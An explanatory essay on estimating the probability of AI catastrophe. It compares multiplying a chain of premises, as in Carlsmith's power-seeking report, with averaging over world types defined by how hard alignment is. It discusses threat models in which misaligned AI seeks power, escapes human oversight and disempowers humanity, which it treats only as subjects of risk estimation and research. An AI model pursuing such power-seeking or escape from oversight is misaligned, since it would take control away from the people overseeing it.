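# Estimating AI catastrophe risk by weighting types of world

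## The premise chain and its problem with dependence

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it leads to catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so the estimate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes the claim after weighing the arguments. One common method, the premise chain, is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Another is to describe several kinds of world that people may be living in, such as one where AI is easy to control and one where it is hard, and estimate the risk in each. The main argument for the second method is that people using a premise chain find it hard to give the later steps the probabilities they should have if the earlier steps had really happened.

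### What the number measures

Published estimates differ in which event they cover. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people could survive it, possibly in large numbers. Extinction means that everyone, or nearly everyone, dies. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) loosely defines an existential catastrophe, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilization could realistically reach. "AI catastrophe" is the broadest term and may include misuse and war, where nobody loses control of an AI system.

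The estimate depends considerably on whether the event is AI takeover or existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks there is a 95% chance that AI permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. In 2023, a panel of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, assessed his report and put the same probability at 40%. Two people who agree on the probability of takeover could therefore give probabilities of existential catastrophe that differ by more than a factor of two.

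Deadlines differ too. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the domain experts gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because the events and deadlines differ.

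Two further terms, alignment and takeoff, recur in nearly every estimate. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how much work this takes for powerful systems. Developers who use machine learning select systems for how well they behave when measured and do not directly set their objectives, so a system could pass every test and still pursue an unintended objective once in use. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff, which takes little time, from a discontinuous one, in which progress exceeds what past trends would have predicted, and a concentrated one, which leaves a single actor far ahead of everyone else. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated. Speed affects the risk because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice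 misbehaviour in weaker systems and respond before stronger ones arrive.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the later discussion of premise chains uses Carlsmith's as its example. His chain concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using models that represent fairly accurately what gaining power would achieve. The probability of each premise in the chain is conditional on all the earlier premises.

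| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
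| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also regards the figure from the chain as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. For instance, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

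Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is fragile. With low-end values for the premises, the product fell to about 1%, and with high-end values it rose to about 40%. Raising the typical factor from 46% to 86% is enough to produce that forty-fold gap. He also tried drawing each probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread a little, but he warns in a footnote that the sampling fails to capture certain correlations. This may be because a computer that draws the six values separately will often pair a high draw on one premise with a low draw on another, and the two partly cancel. But someone who has been too optimistic about alignment may well have been too optimistic about deployment and takeover, and then the errors all push the estimate in the same direction.

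### Where the numbers go wrong

The rule behind the calculation is the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂)

The vertical bar means "given that". The rule extends to any number of steps and holds however strongly the events depend on one another, because the conditional probabilities account for all the dependence. The error arises when people estimate a step without considering what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened, in effect using P(A₃) instead of P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂).

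Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it six times. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, so the chance of a second head is 82%. After two heads the chance of a third is 89%, and for each remaining toss it is about 90% if every toss so far has landed heads. Multiplying these six chances gives a 27% chance of six heads. That is seventeen times the 1.6% we would get by multiplying 50% by itself six times, which wrongly treats the tosses as independent.

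Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, 2016). Yudkowsky thinks Silver was probably imagining Trump as he saw him at the time, trying to collect delegates in the spring, rather than imagining what he would believe about Trump and the world after watching Trump win every earlier stage (quoted at length in Jeff Kaufman, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, 2016).

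The mistake is easy to miss because Silver did formally condition on Trump's survival. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he asks what would follow "If Trump made it this far" and answers that the party would go to great lengths to stop him. But the weaknesses he then lists, such as Trump's unpopularity with independent voters, are the ones Trump had in August 2015. Morris (2016) reported that Silver had also compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who both dropped out early in the 2012 nomination contest. A candidate of that type would be gone by March, so if Trump were still winning then, he would almost certainly be a different type of candidate.

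Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam add a consistency check. Some of Silver's stages were specific to Trump, but all 17 candidates faced a similar series of hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to only 34%, when they should add up to 100% because one of them had to win.

An unlikely event can happen even if the forecast was sound. But *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's own judgment in May 2016 that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A final probability of 12% over six stages implies about 70% at each stage. A moderate failure to update, repeated at every stage, can therefore make the final estimate several times too small.

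Yudkowsky names two other ways long chains produce estimates that are too low. People overlook alternative routes, so they treat an optional stage as a required one. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product further. If an event with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 stages, the stages must average about 99.6% each. Someone who answers 95% for every stage, which doesn't seem pessimistic, gets a final estimate of 29%.

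The number of stages depends partly on who draws up the list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument into four: some systems become capable enough to pose the risk, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and the result is a disempowerment that amounts to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, and he doubts that the exercise does much to remove bias.

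### The reviewers' answers

There is little evidence on whether people who estimate AI risk actually make this mistake. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, and about a dozen reviewers gave their own probabilities for its six premises. With each probability converted to log-odds, the answers correlate positively across reviewers for thirteen of the fifteen pairs of premises. A reviewer who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for the others. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, thirteen or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

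Shared habits of thought could explain the pattern. Someone who expects abrupt jumps in technology will tend to think alignment is hard (premise 3), because methods that work on weak systems may suddenly fail on strong ones. They will also tend to think takeover is likely (premise 5), because a system may suddenly overcome human defences. A strong belief in the power of incentives will raise a person's probabilities for both premise 2 and premise 4.

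The 0.4% deserves almost no weight. A dozen people is a very small sample. One of them, Nate Soares, used a different breakdown with very high probabilities, and the calculation spreads his answers evenly over several premises. One extreme reviewer with nearly the same value in most columns can alone make many correlations positive. The fifteen coefficients also aren't independent, because they all come from the same six columns of answers. If premise 2 correlates with premise 3, and premise 3 with premise 4, then premise 2 will usually correlate with premise 4.

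These correlations describe differences between people, but the fallacy concerns how events depend on each other in one person's view, for example whether she thinks takeover is more likely if alignment proves hard than if it proves easy. If all the reviewers had given identical answers, there would be no correlation to compute, yet each reviewer could still think the events depend heavily on each other. The correlations become relevant to dependence when someone is unsure whose outlook is right. Each premise that comes true is then evidence in favour of the people who expected it, and so a reason for her to move her estimates for all the later premises towards theirs.

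The superforecasters' answers are weak evidence of the same thing. Their median estimates for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six being true was 1%. A gap like this would be expected if the same forecasters gave high, or low, estimates for every premise. It does not show that anyone conditioned badly, because group medians need not multiply out even when every forecaster is consistent. In answer to more direct questions, the panel gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, though the later deadline could account for some or all of the increase.

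### Multiplication and its alternatives

Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, since the chain rule is a theorem. Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky cited that estimate as an egregious example of the error. Kaufman replied that he had made each figure conditional on the ones before it and that he saw no significant alternative route to revival. He conceded that it is very difficult to absorb a surprise one has only imagined. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%. In defense of the method, he argued that businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates for successive steps, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

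That comparison supports the method less than it seems to. A business has typically seen many visitors reach the third step, so its rate for the fourth is already conditional on the first three. Carlsmith's fourth premise has no such measured rate, because nobody has seen a world reach it.

Guessing the probability of the conclusion directly is not obviously safer. As Carlsmith points out, a compressed argument can hide how many things it requires, and some outcomes do require many. Some of his reviewers objected that he had the structure backwards, because a good outcome needs many things to go right and failure can happen in many ways. But that framing can lead to the same error in the opposite direction, since listing two dozen ways to fail and treating them as independent can make survival look hopeless.

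Proper conditioning does not always raise the estimate. If misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that alignment was hard and that safeguards had failed, so premise 5 would look more likely. But the same damage might also provoke product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which Carlsmith counts among the reasons disempowerment might not follow. The right conditional probability has to weigh both effects, and it depends on facts that premise 5 does not cover separately, chiefly how hard alignment is and how much time the takeoff leaves for a response.

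One remedy is to ask about those facts first. In the coin example, once we know which coin came out of the bag, three heads in a row don't change the odds of a fourth. The corresponding proposal for AI is to fix the kind of world before estimating anything else. The estimator supposes that alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, judges how likely catastrophe is in that world, does the same for the other combinations, and averages the answers, weighted by the probability of each kind of world. Dependence hidden in the later steps of a premise chain would then appear as differences between the worlds. How much of it would appear is less certain, because the steps may still depend on one another even when alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are known.

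## How a mixture over worlds is computed

The average over kinds of world is an application of the law of total probability. Take a list of world types, exactly one of which describes the actual world. The probability of a catastrophe C is then

P(C) = Σ P(w) × P(C | w)

where the sum runs over every world type w on the list. P(w) is the weight of a world type, meaning the probability that it is the actual one. P(C | w) is the within-world risk, the probability of catastrophe if that type is the actual one. The total is the mixture estimate. Because the weights add up to 1, it always lies between the lowest and the highest within-world risk.

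The rule only works if the world types don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Someone who lists "alignment is hard" and "takeoff is fast" as two worlds counts a world with both features twice. Someone whose weights add up to 90% has in effect assumed that the missing 10% carries no risk. A world type also has to leave open whether catastrophe follows. "A world where AI escapes human control for good" has a within-world risk close to 100% by definition, so choosing its weight is no easier than answering the original question.

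### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: developers build misaligned systems, the systems escape human oversight, and attempts to correct the problem fail. Alignment may be easy, intermediate or hard, which gives three types of world. Suppose also that the steps are independent within each type of world, so the risk there is the product of the three steps' probabilities.

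| World type | Weight | Misaligned systems are built | They escape oversight | Correction fails | Within-world risk | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 4.00% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 12.96% |
| Average or total | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.38 | | 17.04% |

The mixture estimate is 17.0%. About three quarters of it comes from the hard world, which has only a fifth of the weight. Moving weight from one world to another changes the estimate by the weight moved times the difference between the two worlds' risks. Moving ten points from the easy world to the hard one would therefore add 6.5 points, while moving ten points from easy to intermediate would add only one. Errors in the easy world's risk matter even less. If that risk were 1% instead of 0.2%, the total would rise by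 about a third of a point.

Each of the three averages in the bottom row is correct for its step considered alone. But multiplying them gives 7.0%, well under half the mixture estimate.

The average probabilities of the three steps don't determine how likely all three are to happen together. That probability could be as high as 38%, the probability of the least likely step, or as low as 0%, if the steps exclude one another. The figure of 7.0% is right only if the steps are independent, and they aren't, because all three are likely in the hard world and unlikely in the easy one.

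### The same answer from a chain

A premise chain also gives 17.0%, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Supposing that a step has happened changes the weights of the worlds. The hard world has a weight of 0.2, and developers in it build misaligned systems with probability 0.9, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the total probability of 0.42 that developers build such systems. Given that they have built them, the hard world's weight rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.42, or 43%.

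| What the estimator supposes has happened | Easy | Intermediate | Hard | Probability of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.42 |
| Developers have built misaligned systems | 9.5% | 47.6% | 42.9% | 0.60 |
| The systems have also escaped oversight | 3.2% | 39.7% | 57.1% | 0.676 |

The last column shows the correct chain, and 0.42 × 0.60 × 0.676 is again 17.0%. The probabilities within each world are the same, but the chance that correction fails has risen from 38% to almost 68% because the easy world, where correction nearly always works, now has very little weight in the average.

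The two methods are therefore logically equivalent, so a mixture does not fix any mathematical flaw in a chain such as Carlsmith's. If a mixture has an advantage, it is that people may find its inputs easier to judge.

To arrive at 0.676, the estimator has to imagine two failures, infer from them that alignment is probably hard, and then judge how well correction would work in the worlds that remain likely. An estimator who adjusts only halfway, from 0.44 to 0.52 for the second step and from 0.38 to 0.53 for the third, gets 11.5%. With the mixture, the estimator judges how well correction works if alignment is hard, without having to reason backwards from the failures, because the multiplication reweights the worlds.

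However, the mixture needed eleven numbers, while the chain needed three. The eleven were nine step probabilities and two weights, which fixed the third weight. A failure of imagination can still distort the estimate. If an estimator only half-believes in the hard world, and lowers its three probabilities from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the mixture falls to 10.0%.

An estimator can use the equivalence to check her answers. She builds the mixture, works out the conditional probabilities it implies, and compares them with the ones she would give directly. If the mixture implies 68% for the last step and she would have said 45%, at least one of her answers has to change, though the comparison doesn't show which.

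### How much the dependence adds

For two steps A and B, there is a short formula for the gap between the product of the averages and the correct answer:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(P(A | w), P(B | w))

The last term is the covariance between A's and B's probabilities across worlds. To calculate it, we subtract A's average probability from its probability in each world, multiply the result by the same difference for B, and take the weighted average of these products. The formula assumes that A and B are independent within each world. If they aren't, it needs another term, the weighted average of their covariances within each world.

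For the first two steps in the example, the easy world contributes 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.42) × (0.2 − 0.44), or about 0.031, to the covariance. Both probabilities are below average there, so the product is positive. The hard world contributes about 0.035, because both probabilities are above average, and the intermediate world contributes only 0.002. The total covariance is 0.067. Adding it to 0.42 × 0.44 = 0.185 gives 0.252, the probability that developers build misaligned systems and that these escape oversight. Applying the formula again to this combined event and the third step gives 0.252 × 0.38 plus a covariance of 0.075, or 17.0% as before.

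Software engineers encountered the same mathematics when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, recount that early users of this approach hoped the versions would fail independently, but experiments found that their failures were highly dependent. The explanation they describe is that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For a flight control system, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying straight and level in calm air. If one version fails on an unknown input, that input was probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the two fail independently on each particular input.

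Littlewood and colleagues extended the argument to the search for faults in a single program, where each fault corresponds to a type of world. They assumed that two search procedures are independent for any given fault, and proved that the chance of both missing a randomly chosen fault exceeds the product of their separate chances if and only if their chances of missing each fault have a positive covariance across faults. If engineers run the same procedure twice, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Multiplying the separate chances then understates the chance that both runs miss a fault, unless every fault is equally hard to find. With two different procedures the covariance can be negative, because one may be good at finding the faults that the other tends to miss.

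Engineers can estimate the covariance from data by counting how often each procedure finds each kind of fault. But with AI there will only ever be one actual world, so the covariance describes somebody's beliefs about which world that is.

Factors other than alignment difficulty can also link the steps. *Safety cases* are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses one which claims that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the system down may all depend on the same budget, team and research insights. A shortage of money or staff could then weaken both oversight and correction, whether alignment is easy or hard. An estimator who thinks this matters would also have to divide the worlds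 by the quality of safety work.

### When people are more careful in harder worlds

So far the covariance has been positive, so the product of averages has been too low. The covariance can also be negative, which makes the product too high. This could happen if people see frightening failures early when alignment is hard and prepare thoroughly for the next ones, but become complacent when it is easy. For example, with the same weights and the first two steps unchanged, correction might fail with probability 0.9 in the easy world, 0.4 in the intermediate one and 0.2 in the hard one.

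The within-world risks are now 1.8%, 10% and 14.4%, and the mixture estimate is 7.6%. The average probability that correction fails has risen to 0.56, so assuming independence and multiplying the averages now overestimates the risk at 10.3%.

The correct chain is 0.42, 0.60 and 0.30. If misaligned systems are built, an escape from oversight is still more likely, because both are more common in harder worlds. But if both happen, correction is less likely to fail, because the two failures are evidence of a world where people have prepared. An estimator who learned from the first example to raise every later probability would get the last one badly wrong. More than half of the remaining risk now comes from the intermediate world, where misaligned systems are fairly common and people are only moderately careful.

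Dependence between the steps justifies a higher estimate only if the later steps are more likely in the same worlds as the earlier ones. This seems plausible for technical failures but is less clear for steps that depend on how governments and companies react.

### Sums over paths

The calculations above assume that every step must happen for disaster to occur. Where any one of several failures is enough, positive dependence lowers the risk instead of raising it. In the original example, the chance that at least one of the first two steps happens is 0.42 + 0.44 − 0.252, or 60.8%, compared with 67.5% if the steps were independent. This drop of 6.7 points equals the rise in the chance that both happen. The expected number of steps that happen is 0.86 in either case, but with positive dependence they are more likely to happen in the same worlds.

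*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that work through a task in several stages. If an error at any stage spoils the run, positively correlated errors tighten the bound on the chance of a spoiled run, by 15% in a worked example with two steps. If the same two steps were instead backups for each other, so that harm occurred only when both failed, the chance of both failing would rise by the same factor.

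Whether catastrophe needs several failures together or just one of several is the kind of question people answer by drawing an *event tree*. Each fork in the tree is an event that either happens or doesn't, each path has a probability found by multiplying along its forks, and the total risk is the sum over all the paths that end in catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with four forks. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It arrives within some chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals are misaligned with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals are aligned at first, it is unable to correct them when they later turn out to be flawed, with probability p₄. The probability of doom, meaning extinction or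 permanent disempowerment, is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, misalignment from the start contributes 12.5% and later failure another 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A premise chain that followed only the first path would leave out a third of the risk. These numbers are illustrative, since Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. They also show that different values can lead to nearly the same total. If AI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment each have probability 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5, the total is about 20%. They don't regard such cases as equivalent, because the chances of the various good outcomes differ, and so the expected economic benefits do too.

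An event tree and a mixture are easy to confuse because both are sums of products. A fork in a tree is an event that may or may not happen, while a world type is a background condition that can affect every fork. In this tree, misaligned goals are a result of how development went, which is different from alignment being hard, since developers may fail at an easy problem or succeed at a hard one. Using a tree helps forecasters avoid overlooking alternative routes to catastrophe, and using a mixture helps them avoid forgetting what the earlier steps would have revealed.

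The second mistake is therefore still possible in a tree with a single number at each fork. In another invented case, two worlds are equally likely. In the hard world p₃ and p₄ are both 0.9, and in the easy world both are 0.1. The probability of arrival is 0.5 in both worlds. Only the probability of takeover varies in the table.

| Takeover probability in the hard world | Takeover probability in the easy world | Mixture estimate |
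|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.75% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20.75% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.75% |

In every row, the average at each of the four forks is 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula gives 18.75%. That is too high for the top row, because misalignment and later failure are alternative routes that are both likely in the same world. If takeover is also more likely in the hard world, the estimate rises above 18.75%. The bottom row is also plausible. Growiec and Prettner expect that people may voluntarily hand over decisions to save money and keep up with competitors, and people might do so more readily if their systems seemed trustworthy.

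The formula is still correct, because its probabilities are meant to be conditional on the path so far. In the top row, if an AI that has taken over has aligned goals, there is a 90% chance that the world is the easy one. The right value of p₄ is therefore 0.18, with which the formula gives 14.75%. Making the world type the first fork of the tree and filling in the other forks separately for each world gives the same result, and turns the tree into a mixture.

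Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the total in a different place. Their outcome E is permanent: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They separate the histories that include a civilization-scale disaster D from those that do not:

P(E) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(E without D)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if the disaster happens. The last term covers cases such as a gradual handover of decisions that people can no longer reverse. Leaving it out requires an argument that its probability is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to the terms.

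The two branches can be added because they are disjoint: a history either includes the disaster or doesn't. But the causes behind them may interact. Heavy dependence on AI, for example, could weaken a society's protection against a disaster and also make a gradual loss of influence more likely. Anyone who learns that this dependence is greater than they had thought needs to raise both terms. Similarly, Q can't be calculated by simply multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because the three outcomes overlap and may share causes.

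Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that preventing some disasters changes the mixture of those that remain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 8% chance of a milder disaster, which becomes permanent 5% of the time, and a separate 2% chance of a severe one, which becomes permanent half the time. The total risk of a permanent disaster is 1.4%, and a disaster of unknown kind has a 14% chance of becoming permanent. If a safety measure prevents all of the milder disasters and none of the severe ones, the total risk falls to 1.0%, but the chance that a disaster becomes permanent rises to 50%. Someone who looked only at that conditional probability would conclude that the measure had made things worse.

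## Sorting worlds by how hard alignment is

The invented example gave numbers for easy, intermediate and hard worlds but didn't define them. To be usable, these categories need definitions that don't overlap, leave no gaps and don't mention the outcome. The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because people who think about AI risk often begin by imagining a disaster.

### Why failure scenarios cannot carry weights

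In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent 135 researchers in AI safety and governance the survey reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the one that happened. Three involved misaligned AI: a single system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI.

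The median answers were close together, between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other", but individual answers varied much more. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more.

These percentages can't serve as weights because they cover only worlds where a catastrophe happens. The risk within each scenario is 100%, so weights that add up to 1 would always give a mixture estimate of 100%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total. Using that figure, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 4% chance would get a 2% chance of one caused by misaligned AI, while someone who thinks it has a 40% chance would get 20%.

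Changes in such percentages are also easy to misread. Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since entering the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett point out that they may have done so because they came to think some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than because they found the scenario's premises less plausible.

Bayes' rule connects a world's weight with its share of the catastrophes:

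P(w | C) = P(w) × P(C | w) / P(C)

The left-hand side is the share, the probability that w was the actual world if a catastrophe has occurred. To get from the share to the weight, we multiply by P(C) and divide by the within-world risk. In the invented example, the shares look very different from the weights:

| World type | Weight | Within-world risk | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 0.2% | 0.47% |
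| Intermediate | 40% | 10% | 23.47% |
| Hard | 20% | 64.8% | 76.06% |

An estimator who mistook the shares for weights would get 51.6% instead of 17.0%, because she would count the hard world's danger twice, once in its share and once in its risk.

If the world types form a partition and she knows the risk in each, she can recover the right answer from the shares. She divides each share by the corresponding risk and adds up the results, which gives 1/P(C). Here the sum is 5.87, so P(C) is again 17.0%. But the result depends heavily on the smallest shares. If she had put the three shares at 1%, 23% and 76%, the estimate would have been 11.8%. The method doesn't work for failure scenarios, because the worlds without a catastrophe have a share of zero and a risk of zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

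The survey's scenarios may not divide the catastrophes cleanly. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote some exclusions into the descriptions, such as leaving misuse in war out of the "misuse" scenario, but they acknowledge problems with mutual exclusivity. They also acknowledge that respondents may have understood the catastrophe itself differently. They had meant to count a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI if an aligned AI would have prevented it, but the instructions didn't make that clear.

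In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines that the transition to very capable AI has gone badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused this. His candidates are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people seizing power, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine. He says these can overlap, and guesses that if things do go badly, a hot mess will be the cause.

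Barak had a good reason to start from failure. He wanted to find out which precautions against one disaster make another more likely. For example, restricting access to powerful models hinders misuse but concentrates power. Answering that question doesn't require weights. We also can't tell much from his guess about the hot mess about how likely it is. Since he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, we can infer only that he gives the hot mess less than 50%.

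### Anthropic's three scenarios

The AI company Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the spectrum of alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, there is very little chance that safety failures in advanced AI lead to catastrophe, because existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic's examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating according to written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible. It can be prevented, but only with a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable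 than they are, or give it their values, and so they must not build one.

Anthropic's scenarios divide a single spectrum, so they should cover every case, though the boundaries between them are less clear. Anthropic groups the pessimistic scenario with a "near-pessimistic" one, in which it might help direct a collective effort towards safety research while AI progress halts. But if that research could succeed given enough time, the problem is solvable, and the near-pessimistic scenario is intermediate by the definitions. An estimator would have to decide where it belongs before assigning weights.

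The more serious problem is that the optimistic definition includes the phrase "very little chance", which makes it circular for anyone estimating the risk from safety failures. The risk in optimistic worlds is low by definition, so all the uncertainty moves into the weight given to those worlds, which is nearly as hard to judge as the total risk.

Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 50% chance that existing techniques are sufficient, and a 6% chance of catastrophe even then, because developers might apply them carelessly. If "optimistic" means that existing techniques are sufficient, she enters a weight of 50% and a risk of 6%, and anyone can dispute either number. If it means that catastrophe is very unlikely, she has to move the worlds with careless developers out of the 50% and into another category. Her opinion about carelessness still affects the result, but readers can no longer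 see it separately from the weights.

A circular definition also makes evidence harder to use. A successful test of a training technique is evidence that the technique works, but it is much weaker evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, because catastrophe also depends on whether developers use the technique.

The intermediate scenario has a milder form of this problem, because a catastrophe described as "possible or even plausible" can't have a probability near zero. The pessimistic scenario doesn't have it, because even if alignment is unsolvable, people could avoid harm by realising this in time and stopping development. The risk in that world therefore depends largely on what governments and companies do.

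An easy way to repair the optimistic definition is to keep only the part about existing techniques. The original wording sets only the risk from safety failures. Anthropic expects intentional misuse and shifts in international power to remain dangerous in the optimistic scenario, so an estimate of AI catastrophe in the broad sense would still need a within-world risk for that scenario. Anthropic also wrote the definitions to plan its research, and circularity matters less for that purpose.

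### Olah's comparison with other projects

In 2023 Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, presented the spectrum in a social media thread, using other scientific and engineering problems to illustrate levels of difficulty. Alignment might be trivial, as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as settling whether P equals NP (an open problem in theoretical computer science), or impossible.

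Alignment's difficulty on this scale doesn't determine whether developers will succeed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks alignment is at the steam engine end of the scale if developers only need to train away problems they can detect. He says they could still fail in that case, though he doesn't expect them to.

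The labels are hard to compare, however. Apollo was an expensive engineering project with a clear goal, while nobody knows what a proof about P and NP would require. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* therefore works out how hard each label is before trying to place alignment among them.

People can also use the scale in a circular way. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues against Hubinger that developers are not up to the challenge even in that world. Methods that worked on one system might fail on a more powerful successor before anyone could adjust them, or a company might skip the necessary work for fear of being overtaken. A commenter replied that disagreeing with Hubinger just means saying that alignment is harder than it is in the steam engine scenario. On the commenter's reading, the steam engine scenario might include a takeoff slow enough for developers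 to test their methods.

This is a fair reply to the worry about methods that stop working, since their failure would mean that alignment needs better ones. It doesn't answer the worry about the company in a hurry, because a company can skip alignment work even when that work is easy. If every failure counts as proof that alignment was hard, then "easy" means "turns out well", and the easy world has no risk by definition.

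### The ten-level scale

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) defines each level by the techniques that would be sufficient to align transformative AI, rather than by comparisons. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society radically.

| Level | What would be sufficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, as long as nobody trains the system towards clearly bad goals |
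| 2 | Careful use of human feedback (RLHF) |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by research that AI systems carry out |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines a system's internal processes for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why misalignment arises |
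| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise what they learn |
| 9 | A fundamentally new approach that abandons deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible in principle |

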